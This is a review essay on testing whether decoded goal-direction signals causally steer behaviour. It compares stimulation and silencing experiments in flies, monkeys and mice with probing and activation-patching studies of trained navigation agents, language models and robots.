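A large mediated effect shows only that the signal is on a route from the goal to the turn, not what the signal represents. For example, the nerve cells that move a fly's legs carry almost all of the goal's effect on turning, but they don't represent the difference between goal and heading. The signal could be a setpoint, a control error or a planned turn to face the goal. Moving the goal by 40° changes all three by 40°, so patching in any of these changes could produce the same extra turn.

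Researchers can repeat the analysis with heading as the cause to help determine whether the signal is a setpoint or a control error. Rotating the agent changes the control error but not the setpoint, so a control error should mediate the effects of both rotating the agent and moving the goal, while a setpoint should mediate only the effect of moving the goal.

A planned turn could also mediate both, but an experimenter can distinguish it from a control error by adding a constant to the signal at every step. Suppose the agent corrects half of its goal bearing at each step, and the experimenter adds 10° to the left. If the signal is the control error, the agent settles on a course 10° to the left of its goal, where the altered error is zero. If the signal is the planned turn, the agent settles 20° to the left, where its own correction of 10° to the right cancels the addition.

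## What happened when such signals were changed in animals?

Experimenters can stimulate chosen cells in an animal to test whether their activity is enough to change a turn. They can also silence the cells, which stops them from signalling, to test whether the animal needs them to make the turn.

### Moving the goal with a laser

Mussells Pires and colleagues gave FC2 cells CsChrimson, a channel that activates a cell when light hits it. While a fly walked with the bright bar as its landmark, a laser activated the FC2 cells in one of two patches of the fan-shaped body. The laser alternated between the patches, stimulating for 30 seconds at a time with a minute between stimulations. The patches were about half the structure's width apart, which corresponds to half a circle of goal directions. If the bump sets the goal, the fly should therefore hold one heading while the laser is on the first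 patch and roughly the opposite heading while it is on the second.

In 16 flies, the average headings for the two sites were 166° apart. The prediction was about 180°, or 173° when the researchers calculated it from the exact positions of the laser. The flies' results clustered around this prediction (p = 0.0015). The results of ten control flies, which received the same laser treatment but lacked the light-sensitive channel, did not cluster around it (p = 0.93).

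Walking steadily in a new direction is much stronger evidence than a disrupted path would have been. Interfering with almost any cell could make a fly wander, by upsetting its compass, its legs or its motivation, but very few interventions would make it walk steadily at a predicted angle to its old direction. General effects of the laser, such as heat, can't explain the difference between the two sites, because they should be about the same at both.

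The result also fits a setpoint better than a turn command. The flies tended to settle on a heading, whereas a constant turn command lasting 30 seconds would have sent them round in circles. They walked faster when they faced the predicted goal.

The two sites were always about half a circle apart, so the experiment doesn't show that the course shifts in proportion to the bump. Moving the bump by 30°, 60° and 90° would test this. Flies that had been standing still took longer to reach the predicted heading, or were less likely to reach it, so moving the goal signal doesn't guarantee a turn.

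### Stimulating the cells that compare heading with goal

If the left-right difference in PFL3 activity steers the fly, creating a difference should make it turn. Mussells Pires and colleagues activated the PFL3 endings on one side of the brain for two seconds at a time, five times on each side in random order. They imaged the same cells during the stimulation to check its strength. The flies turned toward the stimulated side, and control flies without the channel needed for activation did not (p = 0.00002).

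The researchers repeated the experiment with PFL1 cells, which have a similar shape but different connections. The laser activated these cells strongly, but the flies turned no more than the controls (p = 0.76). So strong one-sided activity in this part of the brain doesn't automatically make a fly turn.

In 8% of the PFL3 trials, the fly did not turn toward the stimulated side, even though the imaging showed more activity there. Mussells Pires and colleagues suggest that later stages can block the signal. A researcher who saw only those trials might conclude that PFL3 cells do not influence steering.

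These results place PFL3 cells upstream of the turn, but they don't show that the cells carry a control error, because an artificial turn command on one side would also turn the fly that way. The evidence for an error comes from the recordings, in which the left-right difference in PFL3 activity followed the angle between heading and goal.

PFL2 cells affect turning differently, in that they influence how fast the fly turns but don't determine which way. Westeinde and colleagues made these cells sensitive to ATP and applied short pulses of it, while an electrode in one PFL2 cell confirmed that the cells responded. In 12 flies, the pulses increased turning speed compared with 11 controls, but the direction was often unpredictable. One fly turned right after the first two pulses and left after the last two. Flies that were walking forward also began stepping backward.

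### Silencing the goal circuit

To test whether flies need PFL3 cells, Mussells Pires and colleagues blocked the cells' output with tetanus toxin and gave the flies the wind task, in which a fly must return to a remembered wind direction after the air stops. Their genetic tools reached only about 10 of the 24 PFL3 cells, so they expected flies to lose some goal directions and keep others. They therefore tested six directions, counting a direction as correct if the fly's average heading was within 30° of it.

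Silenced flies held between 0.55 and 1.33 fewer correct directions than controls, depending on the comparison. The effect is small, but it matches the researchers' simulations of switching off 7 to 17 randomly chosen PFL3 cells.

The reduction was significant in two separate runs with the main genetic line (p = 0.04 and p = 0.0000005), but not with a second line (p = 0.07) or with a different way of blocking the cells (p = 0.15). The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. In the second run, the silenced flies were also worse at facing the wind while it was blowing, which suggests a more general problem. When the researchers compared only flies with similar errors during the wind, the silenced flies still had larger errors afterwards (p = 0.0006). The toxin also reached some other cell types.

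Silencing the EPG compass cells had a clearer effect. The flies still turned into the wind while it blew, but did not return to that direction after it stopped. They therefore needed the compass to make this turn only when they could no longer feel the wind. An experimenter who silenced EPG cells only while the wind blew would have wrongly concluded that they play no part in steering.

Siliciano and colleagues obtained similar results in 2026 with flies tracking an odour plume. They used a channel that silences cells under green light, and tested each fly with the light on and off. Each time a fly left the plume, the plume's edge moved 20 mm further away, so the fly had to keep heading toward it for longer than usual. With the EPG cells silenced, 12 flies made fewer returns to the plume and travelled further upwind between them (p < 0.01). The light had no such effect on six control flies.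 Silencing FC2 cells impaired tracking similarly in groups of 9 to 14 flies (p < 0.01).

EPG-silenced flies that failed to return often wandered off upwind, as flies tend to do when they have no memory of a plume. This suggests that they lost the drive to return but kept a separate drive to walk upwind. However, silencing lasted a whole trial, so it may have stopped the flies from learning the direction of the edge as well as from steering by it. Silencing the cells only after a fly has learned the direction would test their role in steering separately from learning.

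### DNa02 predicts turns but is hard to miss

When Rayshubskiy and colleagues activated either the left or right copy of the steering neuron DNa02 for half a second in 16 flies, the flies turned only slightly toward that side on average. Recordings suggest that the effect should be large, because DNa02 becomes active before a turn and the difference in activity between its two copies is proportional to turning speed. The average turn was still larger than expected by chance. The researchers tested this by randomly assigning a side to each of 17 flies that had the channel used for activation in both copies, then calculating how large an average turn could arise that way.

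They then silenced both copies in flies walking freely in a small arena, with the light on for two minutes and off for two. The flies' rotation speed did not change. Yang and colleagues ran similar tests on flies walking on a ball and measured the movements of all six legs.

| Change to DNa02 | Study | Effect on turning | Effect on the legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy activated | Rayshubskiy and colleagues | Small turn toward that side | Not reported |
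| One copy activated | Yang and colleagues | Turn toward that side | Shorter strides on that side |
| One copy silenced | Yang and colleagues | Tendency to turn away, not significant | Longer strides on that side |
| Both copies silenced | Rayshubskiy and colleagues | No change in rotation speed | Longer, less frequent steps |
| Both copies silenced | Yang and colleagues | No significant change | No significant change |

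Activating DNa02 makes the fly turn, so the cell is upstream of the turn. It is hard to explain why silencing the cell has so little effect.

One explanation is that other neurons do the same job. Yang and colleagues found direct evidence of this in DNg13, another neuron that carries signals from the brain to the nerve cord. When they injected current to make one DNg13 cell fire more, the fly turned toward that cell's side of the brain, and when they made it fire less, the fly turned the other way. DNg13 receives largely different inputs from DNa02, and none directly from the central complex. Rayshubskiy and colleagues list seven more neuron types that other recent studies have linked to steering. If this many cells help steer, losing one pair should make little difference to an average turn.

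Another is compensation, in which the rest of the system adjusts to the loss. Silencing DNa01, the other steering cell that Rayshubskiy and colleagues studied, made flies less likely to pivot on the inner back leg, yet they rotated just as fast. Silencing DNa02 produced the same tendency, though it wasn't significant. The flies presumably used other leg movements to complete the turn. Steering by a control error would also compensate automatically. If one cell's contribution is missing, the fly turns too little at first, so the error stays large and keeps driving the remaining cells until the fly faces its goal.

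The silencing may also have been too weak. It must have had some effect, because strides changed in two of the three silencing tests. But Rayshubskiy and colleagues describe their effects as weak and warn that their genetic lines also reached a few other cell types.

They also cite a later study that destroyed both DNa02 cells, which significantly slowed the turns flies made to correct errors in their heading signal. We would expect this if DNa02 and other cells together control turning in a feedback loop, because the fly would still correct its course but take longer. Unlike the arena experiment, this study removed the cells completely and measured corrective turns specifically. The arena experiment averaged over all of a fly's turns, many of which may not have depended on the compass. Silencing DNa02 with light just as the scene rotates would show which of these two differences matters.

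The evidence favours redundancy and compensation over weak silencing as the main explanation. Other steering cells exist, and flies can alter their strides without altering their turns.

### Choice signals in the monkey's parietal cortex

In a well-known experiment on monkeys, silencing the cells that best predicted behaviour had the least effect on it. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, trained two monkeys to judge which way a pattern was moving and report it by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from two areas of the cortex. Area MT responds to visual motion. Cells in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) gradually change their firing as evidence for one choice builds up, so many researchers thought the decision took place there.

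The researchers measured each cell's choice probability, which is how well its firing predicts the monkey's choice when the stimulus stays the same. Chance is 0.5. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so LIP looked much more important for the decision.

They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences cells, and used electrodes to confirm that nearby cells had stopped firing. Six injections into MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Twenty-one injections into LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which was not significant (p = 0.16). The LIP injections also did not bias the monkeys toward either target.

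In another task, where the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets, the LIP injections made them choose the target on the side opposite the injection 8.88% less often. The drug therefore reached cells that matter for choosing where to look, even though it hardly changed motion judgements.

Katz and colleagues considered whether other areas had taken over from LIP. Performance showed no sign of recovery within or across sessions. They also ran six sessions with both targets on the side affected by the drug, so that the opposite hemisphere could help less, and again found no clear effect. They accept that very fast compensation is still possible.

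*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022) disputes the conclusion of Katz and colleagues. In experiments on four monkeys, two judging motion and two judging which of two targets appeared first, silencing parietal cortex impaired decisions, but the brain compensated on two time scales. The study also found the relevant cells across a broad stretch of LIP. Katz and colleagues estimated that their drug spread about 2.5 mm from the injection, which may have left many of these cells working.

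*A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that when part of the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps control eye movements, was silenced, activity in LIP built up for longer and was about 28% higher just before the decision ended. This suggests that the step that ends a decision comes after LIP. But it doesn't show that LIP determines the choice, because activity that only copied evidence accumulated elsewhere would also keep rising if something else delayed the decision.

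*Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* measures choice probability in the electrical field around the cells, before and after a drug stops them firing. Any choice signal that remains can't come from the silenced cells and probably arrives from elsewhere. This design could help to distinguish signals that cause a choice from signals that only reflect it.

LIP may well contribute to decisions when nothing compensates for its loss. But even if it does, choice probability poorly predicted the size of LIP's effect.

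### Mice that steered by decoded activity

Another approach is to let the decoded signal control what the animal sees. In *An optical brain-machine interface reveals a causal role of posterior parietal cortex*, Sorrell, Wilson and colleagues (2025) imaged the posterior parietal cortex of mice navigating in virtual reality and trained a decoder to estimate each mouse's heading and speed from the activity. They then disconnected the mouse's movements from the virtual scene and used the decoder's output to move the scene instead.

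The mice could reach their goals immediately, with no sign of learning or adapting. This matters because animals can learn to control a device with activity that normally has nothing to do with the task. During successful trials, the decoded path also diverged from the mouse's physical movements, so the decoder was not simply reading leg movements. Sorrell and colleagues conclude that the activity relates to the path the mouse intends to take.

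The experiment shows that the activity contains enough information to steer by, but not that the mouse's brain uses it, because the experimenters built the route from the activity to the movement. A signal that only copied an intended turn could steer the scene just as well, even if it normally had no effect on the legs.

It is also possible that the decoded signal reflects where the mouse is rather than where it intends to go. *Decision and navigation in mouse parietal cortex* found that position and heading alone predict much of the activity in this area, and that adding the mouse's decision improves the prediction only slightly. A decoder trained on successful runs could learn which way mice usually face at each position. It would then guide the mouse along the usual route using only a signal for the mouse's position. This explanation would be less likely if the interface also worked with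 a new goal or from unfamiliar starting points.

Training seems to affect how much mice rely on their posterior parietal cortex to navigate. In *Cognitive experience alters cortical involvement in goal-directed navigation*, experimenters used light to silence cortical areas on some trials. Mice that had learned only a simple navigation task performed it almost as well with the posterior parietal cortex silenced. Mice that had first learned harder versions, in which they had to remember a cue through a delay or switch between rules, relied heavily on the area when they moved to the simple task.

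So two animals can perform the same task with different parts of the brain. A silencing result from animals with one history may not hold for others that behave identically. The same limit could apply to LIP experiments, since the monkeys in them have usually had long training.

### Why these experiments don't give a mediated share

If stimulating the cells makes an animal turn, this shows that the activity the experimenter imposed can cause turns. The animal's natural signal may be too weak to have the same effect. If silencing the cells impairs the animal's performance, this shows that it needs them for that task, but not what their activity represents. The cells might only keep the animal alert or walking.

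Neither test measures how much of a goal's effect on turning passes through the signal. That would require comparing turns across all four combinations of old and new goal location and old and new signal value. In the FC2 experiment, the laser changed the signal, but nobody moved a real goal. The observed 166° is 96% of the predicted 173°, but the prediction is the distance between two laser sites converted to an angle, not the effect of moving a goal. The 96% is therefore not the share of a goal's effect that passes through the signal.

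Silencing FC2 neurons doesn't supply the missing comparison, because it removes the goal signal instead of holding it at its old value. A fly without FC2 activity may have no goal direction.

Combining the two fly methods could provide the missing measurements. After a fly has learned to return to the edge of an odour plume, experimenters could tilt the plume by 45°. Normally, the fly then learns to return in a direction 45° from the old one. They could repeat the experiment while using a laser to hold the FC2 bump at the old direction. If the fly's returns still shifted by 15°, a third of the effect would bypass the bump. They would also need to move the bump by 45° without tilting the plume, to check whether the route through the bump interacts with the others. The imposed bump would have to be about as strong as a natural one, because an unusually strong bump could override the other routes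 and make the bump's share of the effect look too large.

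## What has been found in trained artificial agents?

The comparisons missing from the fly experiments should be easy to make in a network, but few studies of navigating agents have made them. Most studies also decode something other than a goal bearing, such as the goal's location or the agent's planned moves, which limits what can be concluded from their interventions.

### The location of the cheese

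Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent trained to reach a piece of cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner, much as the coin-collecting agent ran to the end of its level.

About halfway through the network, the activity forms 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid whose positions correspond to places in the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through these channels and found 11 that tracked the location of the cheese.

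They then replaced the activity of the 11 channels with activity recorded in a different maze, and checked whether the agent's most probable move changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. The 11% must come from something else in these channels, perhaps the walls, because the two mazes had different layouts. The difference is good evidence that the cheese's location in these channels affects the agent's moves.

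Mini and colleagues also set just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage of the network to +5.5. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was much harder to send to some places than others, especially those far from the route to the top-right corner.

To compare methods, Mini and colleagues measured the probability that the agent would take the direct path to a chosen square, averaged over the moves along the path. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square raised the probability further. They conclude that the network has other circuits that track the cheese. That is plausible, but a hand-drawn spot of activity may also imitate the natural signal poorly, in which case the 11 channels could account for more of the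 cheese's effect than the edits suggest.

The 40% also doesn't measure how much of the cheese's effect on the agent's move passes through the channels. Calculating that share would require knowing how often the move changes when only the cheese's position changes within the same maze. If that figure were 45%, the channels would probably carry most of the effect, and if it were 90%, probably less than half.

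A signal for the goal's location is closer to a setpoint than to a bearing or an error, because it doesn't change when the agent moves. Suppose the cheese is in column 10 and an experimenter moves the agent from column 4 to column 15 of the same row. The cheese was six columns to the right of the agent and is now five columns to the left, but the signal still indicates column 10. Later layers have to combine this location with the agent's position to work out which side the cheese is on. They also have to account for the walls, since a route to cheese on the right may begin with a move to the left. The agent has no heading to compare with a goal direction, because it can move up, down, left or right without having to face that way.

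The goal signal's influence also varied from maze to maze. In about 5,000 mazes, Mini and colleagues used three distances, including the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, to predict whether the agent would go to the cheese. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". A researcher who tested only mazes with distant cheese could find a clear goal signal that had little effect on the agent's moves.

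### Planned moves in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. The network runs three rounds of computation, called ticks, before each move.

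Bush and colleagues decoded what the agent was going to do on each square of the board. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen. Each probe received only the 32 values that the network layer held for that square. Probes fitted to the board itself did much worse, so the probes fitted to the network's values were not simply solving the puzzle themselves.

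To test whether these plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move to the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added directions of similar size from probes with random weights.

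| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did better in every comparison, but random probes also worked in about 30% of levels in most conditions. The random probes' success rate had a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points across five probes. Any disturbance along the short route may sometimes divert the agent from it. The result for boxes in layer 3 is the most convincing because random changes there almost never worked.

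Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plans came to match the agent's later behaviour better. This improvement could not come from a record of past moves, because the agent had not moved.

Whether a plan causes the command or is an early form of it depends on which part of the plan one looks at. Suppose the agent is about to step into the square to its right, and the probe reads "enters from the left" for that square. This reading is the next move, so changing it is much like changing the command. For a square ten moves away, the same reading describes a later command, and changing it can affect the present move only if the network uses later parts of a plan to choose earlier ones.

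The interventions changed both kinds of square at once. Most of the changes removed the short route, but one added the start of the long route. Bush and colleagues give examples in which the decoded plan then switched to the long route, which suggests that the network rebuilt its plan around the changes. Distant parts of the plan therefore probably help cause the present move. A cleaner test would change only squares the agent would reach several moves later and check whether its next move changed.

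These findings don't show that the plan is a control error, meaning a signal of the difference between the agent's position and its goal. A control error would change as soon as an experimenter moved the agent. Bush and colleagues show examples of plans that adapt when walls appear or disappear, but an agent could revise a plan without representing that difference.

### Memories injected into recurrent policies

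Other experiments changed an agent's memory of an entire route. Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained a recurrent network to find a goal in 10 × 10 mazes in which about 30% of the squares were obstacles. The agent saw only the 3 × 3 squares around it. Each time it reached the goal, it returned to the start but kept its hidden state, so on the next attempt it could use what it had learned. In 10,000 new mazes, it reached the goal 96% of the time.

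The agent typically explored for about 250 steps before it settled on a good route. Li and Liu took the hidden state from an agent that had settled and put it into an agent at the start. The second agent then typically settled after about 50 steps. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same experiment with more detail and controls.

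To find out which part of the hidden state mattered, Li and colleagues turned each route into a small blurred picture. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of hidden values that correlate best with combinations of pixels. The ten strongest correlations were all above 0.7. They also generated random hidden states that would produce the same actions as the trained network, and for these the correlations fell rapidly after the third. The trained network's hidden state therefore contained information about the route beyond the next action.

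When the researchers kept only the combinations most correlated with behaviour and randomised the rest, the injected agent still settled after about 50 steps. When they randomised only the most correlated combinations, the agent again took about 250 steps. General damage is unlikely to explain this slowdown, because the agent did about as well as one with no injected memory, so it could still explore and learn, and because randomising the other combinations did not slow it.

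The experiment shows that these parts of the hidden state contain something useful for finding the goal, and that the agent uses it. It doesn't isolate goal direction, because the pictures include the route's direction, length, shape and detours around obstacles. A stored list of moves, a map of the walls or the location of the goal could each have produced the faster start. Li and Liu found that hidden states for different directions formed a ring, which suggests that direction is one of the main things they encode. But the experiment randomised direction together with everything else in the correlated combinations.

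The outcome is also too broad to identify a steering signal, because it measures how soon the agent settles rather than which way it turns. A more specific test would record the agent's state on a route to a goal on the right, then inject that state into an agent whose goal is straight ahead. If the injected direction drives the agent's moves, the agent should set off to the right. It would be better still to change only the direction and keep the remembered walls and distance.

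A settled agent repeats the same route, so its position and hidden state trace a loop. When Li and colleagues disturbed either one, the agent soon returned to the loop. They measured this by running two almost identical copies and tracking the gap between them, which shrank on average in trained networks and grew in random ones.

Part of this recovery may come from the environment, although it resembles an agent correcting its course. The agent returns to the start every time it reaches the goal, which erases any difference in position between the two copies once both have reached it. A random network presumably reaches the goal much less often, so it benefits less from these resets. Measuring recovery within a single attempt, before either copy reaches the goal, would show how much the agent corrects by itself.

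### A goal that patching did not change

The clearest case of a decoded goal with no measured effect comes from a language model that Arghal and colleagues tested in a grid world. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, receives the whole grid as text, writes out its reasoning and then chooses to move up, down, left or right. The researchers' probe used the model's activity from just before the reasoning began. It found most of the goal squares, but it was imprecise and usually labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal. The single most likely square was on average less than two steps from the real one.

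On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were best moves on the grid that the probe decoded, including its positions for the agent and the goal. The real grid predicted the moves slightly better. Arghal and colleagues suggest that many of the model's mistakes came from an imprecise representation of the grid, because 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. But 61 to 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded grid were right on the real one, depending on the size of the grid, so the decoded positions don't explain the model's moves any better than the real ones do.

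The patching tests used pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. The researchers kept only pairs for which the model chose a best move in both grids and no move was best in both. They patched activity in four places: the whole text of the grid, only the squares that had changed, and the positions just before and just after the reasoning. Patching layer 7, 15 or 23 alone changed the chosen move in 0 of 456 runs. If the runs were independent, a true rate above about 0.7% would be unlikely to produce this result, so a shortage of data doesn't explain it.

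In a control where the patch should not have changed the best move, the move stayed the same in all 144 runs. This shows that patching didn't disrupt the model, but a patch that did nothing would give the same result.

Patching all layers at once did change the move, which confirms that the experiment could detect an effect. But this result provides little evidence about the decoded goal, because replacing the activity for the whole grid text at every layer is almost the same as showing the model the other grid.

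Single-layer patching may have failed because the decoded goal has no causal role, because the model has backup copies of it, or because the researchers patched in the wrong place. The last two explanations are hard to dismiss. The model can look back at the grid text throughout its reasoning, so it can still read the original goal there after a patch to one layer just before the reasoning. After the reasoning, the model has usually chosen a move and may have written it down, so changing the goal then may be too late. The chosen move is also a less sensitive measure than its probability.

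Patching the entire grid text at layer 7 didn't change the move. Backup copies alone don't explain this, because the patch should also change what later layers compute from that text. Earlier layers may already have passed the necessary information to other positions.

The paper's appendix says that patching all layers always worked, while the main text says that it worked only at the grid text or at the position just before the move. If the main text is right, patching all layers at the position just before the reasoning had no effect, even though the probe decoded the goal there. The best explanation would then be that the model doesn't need this copy of the goal because it can reread the grid. The model could still be using a goal signal to choose its move, but the one the probe found would not be the main one it uses.

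Changing many components together may work better. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes transferring the internal states of 250 attention heads between runs to redirect a language model to another sub-task. The paper uses this large set because it had shown a stronger causal influence in earlier tests. Another language model judges whether the output follows the new sub-task, the original one, a mixture or neither. The "neither" category separates redirecting the model from merely disrupting it. These sub-tasks have no direction in space, so the method would need adapting to test a goal bearing.

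### Robots and other agents with bodies

Agents that turn and move through a scene are closer to the fly. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (2022), Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues probed agents that had to reach a given point or find a given object. They decoded which places the agents could reach, whether the target was visible and how far the agents had come from the start. Silencing certain single units greatly changed the agents' behaviour. As with silencing cells in an animal, this doesn't show what those units represent.

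Some agents receive a control error directly. In Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, the actor, which chooses the action, receives

$$v = \psi(\text{goal}) - \psi(\text{current position}),$$

split into a direction and a length. The function $\psi$ maps positions into a space that the network learns from experience, and the agent recalculates $v$ at every action. In a maze, the direction can reflect the route around a wall, so it is not a compass bearing.

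When the experimenters reversed this direction, the success rate fell from 45.8% to 0.2%. The signal clearly affects the agent's actions, which is unsurprising because the actor has no other information about where the goal is. Testing whether the agent heads for the opposite side, rather than simply failing, would show more about how it uses the direction.

The study also suggests that access to the difference can make control easier to learn. When a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a target, replacing the goal's coordinates with this direction and length raised success from 4.4% to 74.2%. But the same replacement lowered success from 45.6% to 19.5% when a four-legged robot had to push a block out of the way. An agent that receives plain coordinates may therefore benefit from computing a control error itself, but we can't assume that it does.

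The most promising recordings for obtaining a goal bearing come from a real robot. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) studied 262 episodes in which a network controlled the robot's turning speed. A linear readout of the network's memory gave the goal's position relative to the robot. A goal $x$ metres ahead and $y$ metres to the left has a bearing of $\operatorname{atan2}(y, x)$, so a goal 3 metres ahead and 3 metres to the left is at +45°.

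Janny and colleagues also disturbed the robot's dynamics and its odometry, the running estimate of its own movement. Disturbing the odometry resembles the experiments that shifted a fly's compass without turning the fly. If the robot steers by the decoded bearing, a false rotation of 20° to the right in its odometry should shift the bearing 20° to the left, and the robot should then turn left. Researchers could compare the timing and size of the bearing shift and the turn, then patch the bearing to see how much of the turn depends on it.

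Recent work on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, takes a more theoretical approach. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that a robot's actions change the quantities that researchers want to decode. They therefore ask whether a probe can predict a quantity after a given series of actions:

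$$\psi(F_u(x)) = \lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(u).$$

Here $x$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, $u$ the actions, $F_u(x)$ the state after those actions, and $\psi$ the quantity of interest. The vector $\lambda(x)$ is the model's internal activity, and $\gamma(u)$ gives the probe's weights, which depend on the actions.

A goal bearing fits this form easily. If the bearing is $\beta$ and the robot turns left by $a$, the new bearing is

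$$\beta - a = (\beta, 1) \cdot (1, -a).$$

The probe's weights encode the turn, so the model's activity only has to contain the present bearing and a constant. Such a probe could therefore predict the bearing after any turn even if the model had never learned what turning does.

Jeong and colleagues also define a steering test, in which adding more of a chosen vector to the model's activity should change the expected future quantity in only one direction. They tested both ideas on the trained model OpenVLA-OFT, where linear probing and steering remained competitive with much more flexible methods. A graded effect is better evidence of control than the result of one large change. But a vector that directly represents the action could also produce a graded effect, so passing the steering test doesn't show that a vector is a goal signal rather than a command.

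### The evidence compared

The table covers the studies with the most relevant interventions. In all of them, the signal comes before the move by construction, so the timing column lists only additional evidence about timing.

| Study and signal | Timing | Direction of the effect | Disturbance | Intervention on the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini and colleagues: location of cheese | None | Agent often goes to the edited location | Signal follows the cheese when it moves | Move changes in 40% of cases, or 11% if the cheese location is the same |
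| Bush and colleagues: planned moves | Plans improve before the agent moves | Agent takes the planned route | Plans adapt to changed walls in examples | Success in 56 to 99% of levels, or 4 to 34% with random probes |
| Li and colleagues: memory of a route | None | Not isolated | Agent returns to its usual loop | Settling time falls from about 250 to 50 steps, and the gain disappears without the correlated part |
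| Arghal and colleagues: agent and goal squares | None | 82.5% of moves fit the decoded grid | Not a separate test | Move changes in 0 of 456 single-layer runs |
| Swaminathan and colleagues: supplied direction to goal | None | Reversing it prevents success | Agent recalculates it at every action | Success falls from 45.8% to 0.2% |

The strongest result for goal direction itself still comes from Beckmann and colleagues, who removed the decoded direction from their taxi network. It shows that the network needs the signal, but it does not show that shifting the signal by 40° would shift the route by 40°.

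A literature search in December 2026 found no study of trained agents that measured either the lag between a decoded goal bearing and the agent's turns or how much of a moved goal's effect on turning passes through such a bearing. The robot that Janny and colleagues studied and the simulated agent that searches for the place shown in a picture would be good first subjects for these measurements, because both turn and have a memory that researchers can record and change.
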